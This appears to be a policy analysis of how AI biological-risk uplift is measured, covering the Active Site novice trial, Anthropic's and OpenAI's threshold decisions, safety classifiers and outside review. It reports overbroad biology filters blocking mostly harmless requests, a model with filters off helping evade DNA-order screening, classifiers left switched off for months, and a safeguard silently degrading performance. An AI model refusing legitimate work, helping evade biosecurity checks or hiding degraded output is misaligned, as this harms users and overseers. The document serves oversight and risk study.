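The most common mistake with a small trial is to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". Active Site's result is consistent with a doubling, but we can also ask how much it should change someone's mind.

Suppose an evaluator initially thought AI was equally likely to have no effect on novices or to double their odds of completing the core tasks. Learning only that the difference was not significant would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% only to about 40%, because the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting one. Learning the actual counts, four successes with AI and five without, would lower it to about 30%, because, given nine successes in total, that split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the odds. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 14%.

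The trial should therefore lower an evaluator's estimate of uplift, but not to zero. It may also have made people more certain than the data justify. Parry and colleagues report that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from respondents copying one another.

Two null results can also have nearly opposite explanations. The tasks in Anthropic's 2024 pilot were too easy, while those in the Active Site trial were too hard, so people are wrong to cite the two together as repeated evidence that AI doesn't help novices.

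### Applying a result to the wrong people

An uplift figure from one group can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 2% and experts' from 40% to 44%. Someone who knew only the novices' results and the experts' 40% baseline might predict that the experts' rate would also double, to 80%, or also rise by one percentage point, to 41%. Both predictions are wrong, and there is no reason to expect any simple conversion to work.

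The Active Site team contrasts its result with recent demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully with trained researchers. If experts do gain more than novices, the trial with novices is not evidence that a model falls short of CB-2, which concerns a team with scientific training. Success with experts also doesn't show that a model would help novices. PhD biologists who planned useful work with Mythos 5.1 had knowledge that a novice would lack, and each worked with an expert in using language models.

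It is easy to apply a benchmark score to the wrong group of users because the score isn't tied to any particular group. A developer can cite the same VCT result in an argument about novices and in one about specialists, though the questions may resemble the problems that only one of those groups faces.

### Was the Claude Opus 4 decision a false alarm?

A month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, Active Site began giving novices access to that model and others. It found no significant effect, which makes Anthropic's decision look like a false alarm.

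There is a good case for that view. Participants could use the best models from three companies, so they had more help than Opus 4 alone could give. In its written trial, Anthropic had treated scores up to 2.8 times the control group's as acceptable. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval for the risk ratio was just below that, at 2.62. The two ratios aren't interchangeable, since one compares grades for written plans and the other compares how many people finished laboratory work. Still, if the limit was a reasonable guide to practical help, models of that generation probably stayed within it.

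The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues adds to this case, although it may at first look like a reply to the sceptics. The models' bad advice suggests that the 2025 models Anthropic had to judge were not yet good enough to be dangerous in this way, though it is also a reason to worry about later models that no longer give such advice.

However, the trial measured only part of what Anthropic was worried about. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial could not have detected help with obtaining them. Anthropic's written trial did cover planning for acquisition, and Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. The laboratory trial also pooled several companies' models, so it didn't isolate the effect of Opus 4. Its participants were average volunteers, while the threshold covers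 groups as well as individuals.

Whether a later null result contradicts the alarm depends on what the alarm claimed. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying at the release in May 2025, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He said the company wanted to lean towards caution when it could not rule out the risk. A later null result can't make that statement false, because it was about what Anthropic knew at the time.

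This defence is correct, but a developer could use it for almost any decision. Nobody can rule out danger from a poorly tested model, so a developer could justify the same safeguards by testing badly. It is fairer to judge the decision by whether the safeguards' benefits outweighed their drawbacks, given how uncertain the danger was.

Suppose Anthropic had estimated a 10% chance that the model doubled novices' odds of success, and that the safeguards would prevent all the resulting harm. The safeguards would be worth having if the expected harm from such a model was more than ten times their cost. Active Site's result would lower that chance to about 4%, and the harm would then have to be more than about 22 times the cost. That change would rarely alter the decision for dangers on the scale of a pandemic.

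The costs also seem to have been manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic described a moderate increase in the computing needed to run the model, along with more than 100 security controls. In February 2026 it said it had been able to introduce the safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That is the company's own judgement, and it doesn't include the effect on scientists whose legitimate questions the filters blocked.

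Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it is in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests don't show that the risk is high. This uncertainty can justify a company's own precautions, but Anthropic concedes that it makes for "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

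Anthropic's tests probably overstated how much Opus 4 would help an average novice in a laboratory, but the decision was reasonable given what the company knew and what the safeguards cost. It is still unknown whether the model had crossed the threshold.

If 6.6% of people succeeded without AI and AI had no effect, a trial would need about 620 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is eight times the size of Active Site's trial and would cost about $15 million if costs rose in proportion. The results would also apply to a model that Anthropic replaced long ago.

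## How evaluators respond

A developer can't run a trial of that size before each release, so it must decide on weaker evidence. Developers usually add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI does much the same. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it wrote that it was "treating" all three models in the family, including the two cheaper ones, as High in biology and chemistry.

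The best argument for this policy is that safeguards take time to develop. In the post for METR, Luca Righetti distinguishes between when developers should start work on safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. Righetti thinks recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that started only after a trial had shown a danger would have to delay its model or rush out filters untested in use. Introducing filters early gives the developer time to learn from attempts to break them and from customer complaints.

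### What precaution cost with Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, drew many complaints. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When a safety classifier flagged a request, the request went to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

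Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Anthropic instead released the model with a very broad filter and spent several weeks rewriting the rules the classifier learns from. In August it introduced a retrained version that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms, test results and coursework now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

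The 85% figure also gives a rough idea of how broad the first filter was. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If that is right, roughly 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were false alarms by the company's later standard. Some of the other 15 probably were too, because Anthropic deliberately keeps blocking some requests that are very likely benign. The announcement shows how much less often users were blocked, but it gives little evidence about whether the risk changed, because it doesn't report the number of fallbacks or the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

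Anthropic justified the broad filter by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The published trials of this model don't support a claim that strong, because they had either no control group or a very small one.

A looser filter causes fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a check of the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model after its limited release in June 2026. The model responded correctly to 99% of safe biology prompts, so scientists would rarely have seen a false alarm. But it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

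Precaution also depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on one stream of contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The gap began in the same month as the Opus 4 decision. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the traffic came from about 50,000 people hired to give feedback on the models, and it carried a label for internal use. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's main worry is that there may be other, similar mistakes.

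### Harder and more realistic tests

Evaluators have also tried to replace the tests that models have saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists evaluations in three groups: those used for the High biological threshold, those used for the Critical one, and those that are only informational. This makes it easier to see which results could affect a decision.

Besides the small tests of prediction and scientific creativity, OpenAI used a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research. According to the description Turner quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a project on three harmless organisms that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments and had to recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance once the run had started. This test comes close to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns a model connected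 to equipment and working without people, which a quiz can hardly test.

However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and a simulated experiment can fail only in ways its designers thought of. OpenAI also had no "indicative threshold" for concerning uplift on this test, and until it has one, a high score can't trigger any action.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas that are not public, using a version of the model without safeguards. The experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge at the start of a search. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI understandably withheld the details, so outsiders can't check this finding. The short prompts also limit what the test can rule out, because a well-funded team with trained biologists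 would presumably push the model much harder.

Two other new tests use messy material from ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench has 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. Its stated purpose is to help scientists, not to measure danger. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The model gets the information the laboratory had when it made a decision and must commit to the next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

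GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, so the test is far from saturated. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Yet when Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the models turned out to have the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint but a novice usually couldn't, which suggests that the same model might help the scientist more. The grading is based on the laboratory's actual decision, which isn't always the best one available, so a model that proposed something better would lose marks.

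Critics of cyber ranges had objected that their designers build in the weaknesses. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute built a company network called Zero Energy, put its design through a security review and planted no route for an attacker. Both models still broke in, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The range was the institute's hardest so far, but it may already be too easy to show differences between the best models.

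Nobody appears to have checked any of these tests against measured uplift. They are probably better than the old quizzes, since they include ambiguity, long tasks and decisions that the quizzes left out. But this argument rests on the tests being more realistic, and people could once have made a similar argument for VCT.

### Regular trials with people

Righetti's proposal for METR is to run trials like Active Site's about twice a year, separately from any release. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks between trials.

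The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, nearly five times the $0.4 million that Righetti estimates for VCT. A benchmark can also be rerun on every new model, but if it is mainly used to show that models are worse than experts, and models overtake the experts within months, its cost per useful year is much closer to a trial's. Two trials a year at the Active Site price would cost $3.8 million, which companies could share or government institutes could pay. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and Righetti says it is straightforward to let the recruited participants use one more model.

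Active Site's trial pooled several companies' models, but validating benchmarks by comparing their scores with uplift requires a separate group of participants for each model, which adds to the cost. If each trial tested one model, two trials a year would provide six data points for that comparison after three years.

Each point would also be imprecise. Active Site describes its method as repeatable, and reusing the same tasks would allow researchers to combine the control groups from several trials, but this would help only a little. With four control groups combined and 77 people using the new model, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success rises from about 36% to a little over 40%, because the AI group is still small. Combining the AI groups as well would raise it to nearly 80%, but only if the different models gave about the same uplift, and the trial is being repeated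 because their uplift may differ.

Trials of this size are better suited to detecting large gains. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds a gain of 15 percentage points. If the control group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial as large as Active Site's would detect that gain about 85% of the time. So the proposal makes most sense as a way to warn of large changes, with larger trials run if needed.

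Righetti adds the condition that release decisions must be reasonably reversible. If a trial shows that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them, and a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This doesn't work if anyone can download the model's files or if the possible harm in the meantime is too great.

The wait could also be longer than a few months. Active Site published its results more than seven months after its first participants started. At that pace, a result that applied to a model released just after one trial began might take more than a year, with six months until the next trial started and the rest for the work and analysis. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in biology, as they are on AISI's cyber tests, people might already be able to download something nearly as capable by the time a developer tightened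 its safeguards.

### Judgement and reworded thresholds

Anthropic has abandoned fixed levels. Under its current scaling policy, developers should make a strong argument that a model is safe, and they can choose the evidence. This is sensible if every available test is flawed, because a company bound to a bad test would have to act on its results. But Anthropic concedes that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

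Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the risks from its models, shows how much then depends on judgement. The company rated biological risk as low but not negligible. For novel weapons, according to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives

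$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \tfrac{1}{200{,}000} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \tfrac{1}{500}$$

for each actor. Mowshowitz gives the overall estimates as running from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what about ten such actors would produce.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low and asks why the chance of success doesn't depend on how much AI helps. The question matters because if a better model raised that chance from 1% to 10%, the total risk would rise tenfold. But the evidence from tests and trials isn't good enough for Anthropic to determine where in the range a particular model belongs.

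The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In the version in force since 26 May, the criterion is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model might, for instance, let five mediocre teams work three times as fast without replacing a specialist in any of them.

The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic made its closest CB-2 decision so far, on Mythos 5, only weeks later. That doesn't show a bad motive, and the old wording was unusable if, as Anthropic had said in April, many models already met it on a literal reading. But such policies were originally meant to settle in advance what action a given result would lead to, and Mowshowitz no longer takes them literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and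 to act as if an obviously dangerous model had crossed one even when it technically hasn't. He thinks the decisions have mostly been good so far, but he wants a much stricter standard for loosening a rule when a release is pending.

His complaint that nobody has named a number for CB-2 has some force, since the same policy does give numbers for another danger. Anthropic would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI contributions plausibly doubled the pace of progress. A number makes it clear what people disagree about, but it doesn't end the argument. In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three, and objected to the company's decision that it had not crossed this threshold.

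*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* attributes the difficulty to an uneven burden of evidence. An evaluator needs evidence covering nearly the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but one missing or uncertain part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. This can push decisions towards "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose that CB-2 requires eight separate abilities, that a model has all of them, and that the test for each one detects it 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, all eight come out positive with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The other 57% of the time, at least one test would miss an ability the model has, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

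The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, with triggers a developer can measure, such as how long people take to do a task with the model and how much they have to correct it. The developer would commit to the triggers in advance, and once a model reached one, the developer would have to justify *not* adding protections. The author doesn't claim the expertise to set the levels, and expects judgement to remain part of the process.

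Setting triggers would be hard. A trigger set at 30 working days of estimated human work would have fired for Mythos 5 (72.5 days) but not for the newer Mythos 5.2 (15 days), only because the two models were tested on different tasks. Evaluators would need to keep the same task for years and hope that developers didn't train for it and that it didn't become too easy. I still expect such triggers to be better than none, because outsiders could point to a missed one.

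### Outside review

Outside review of the model or the argument also limits a developer's discretion. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such review. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested versions with different safeguards and one with none, and found mixed changes in biology performance rather than a distinct step up.

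The most useful finding was that an early version of the model, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused to help with a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed, but OpenAI fixed a weakness in the model's own refusals, which back up the filters, before release.

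Eighteen days is enough time to run benchmarks and have experts question a model, but far too little for a laboratory trial. SecureBio also wrote several of the benchmarks it uses, including VCT. Its tests are independent of OpenAI, but that doesn't make VCT a better guide to uplift.

Reviewers can also examine a developer's reasoning. SecureBio has done this for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and critics of the Mythos 5.1 decision wanted a similar assessment for every major release. METR (2026) published two reviews of a different part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on automated research. One covers the text as METR first received it, and the other covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first, which shows what Anthropic had argued before an outsider objected.

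These reviews still depend largely on the developer's cooperation. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review by the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

Researchers without special access can check only what companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't sell. Simula also found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks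 without telling the user. Such a safeguard could falsely reassure anyone who tests the public version.

Simula found similar limits at all three companies, though Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. OpenAI's recent outside testing looks stronger, since both SecureBio and AISI have published results for its models with safeguards off. Less is public about how Google DeepMind makes decisions about biological risk. Ho and Berg's 2025 review found that the company relied mostly on benchmarks, without clear risk limits.

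Governments may act before any of this is ready. In 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. It later restored public access to Fable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the episode showed how few processes exist for making such decisions deliberately. SecureBio expects an improvised response to be more dangerous in biology than in computer security, where the warning signs were relatively clear.
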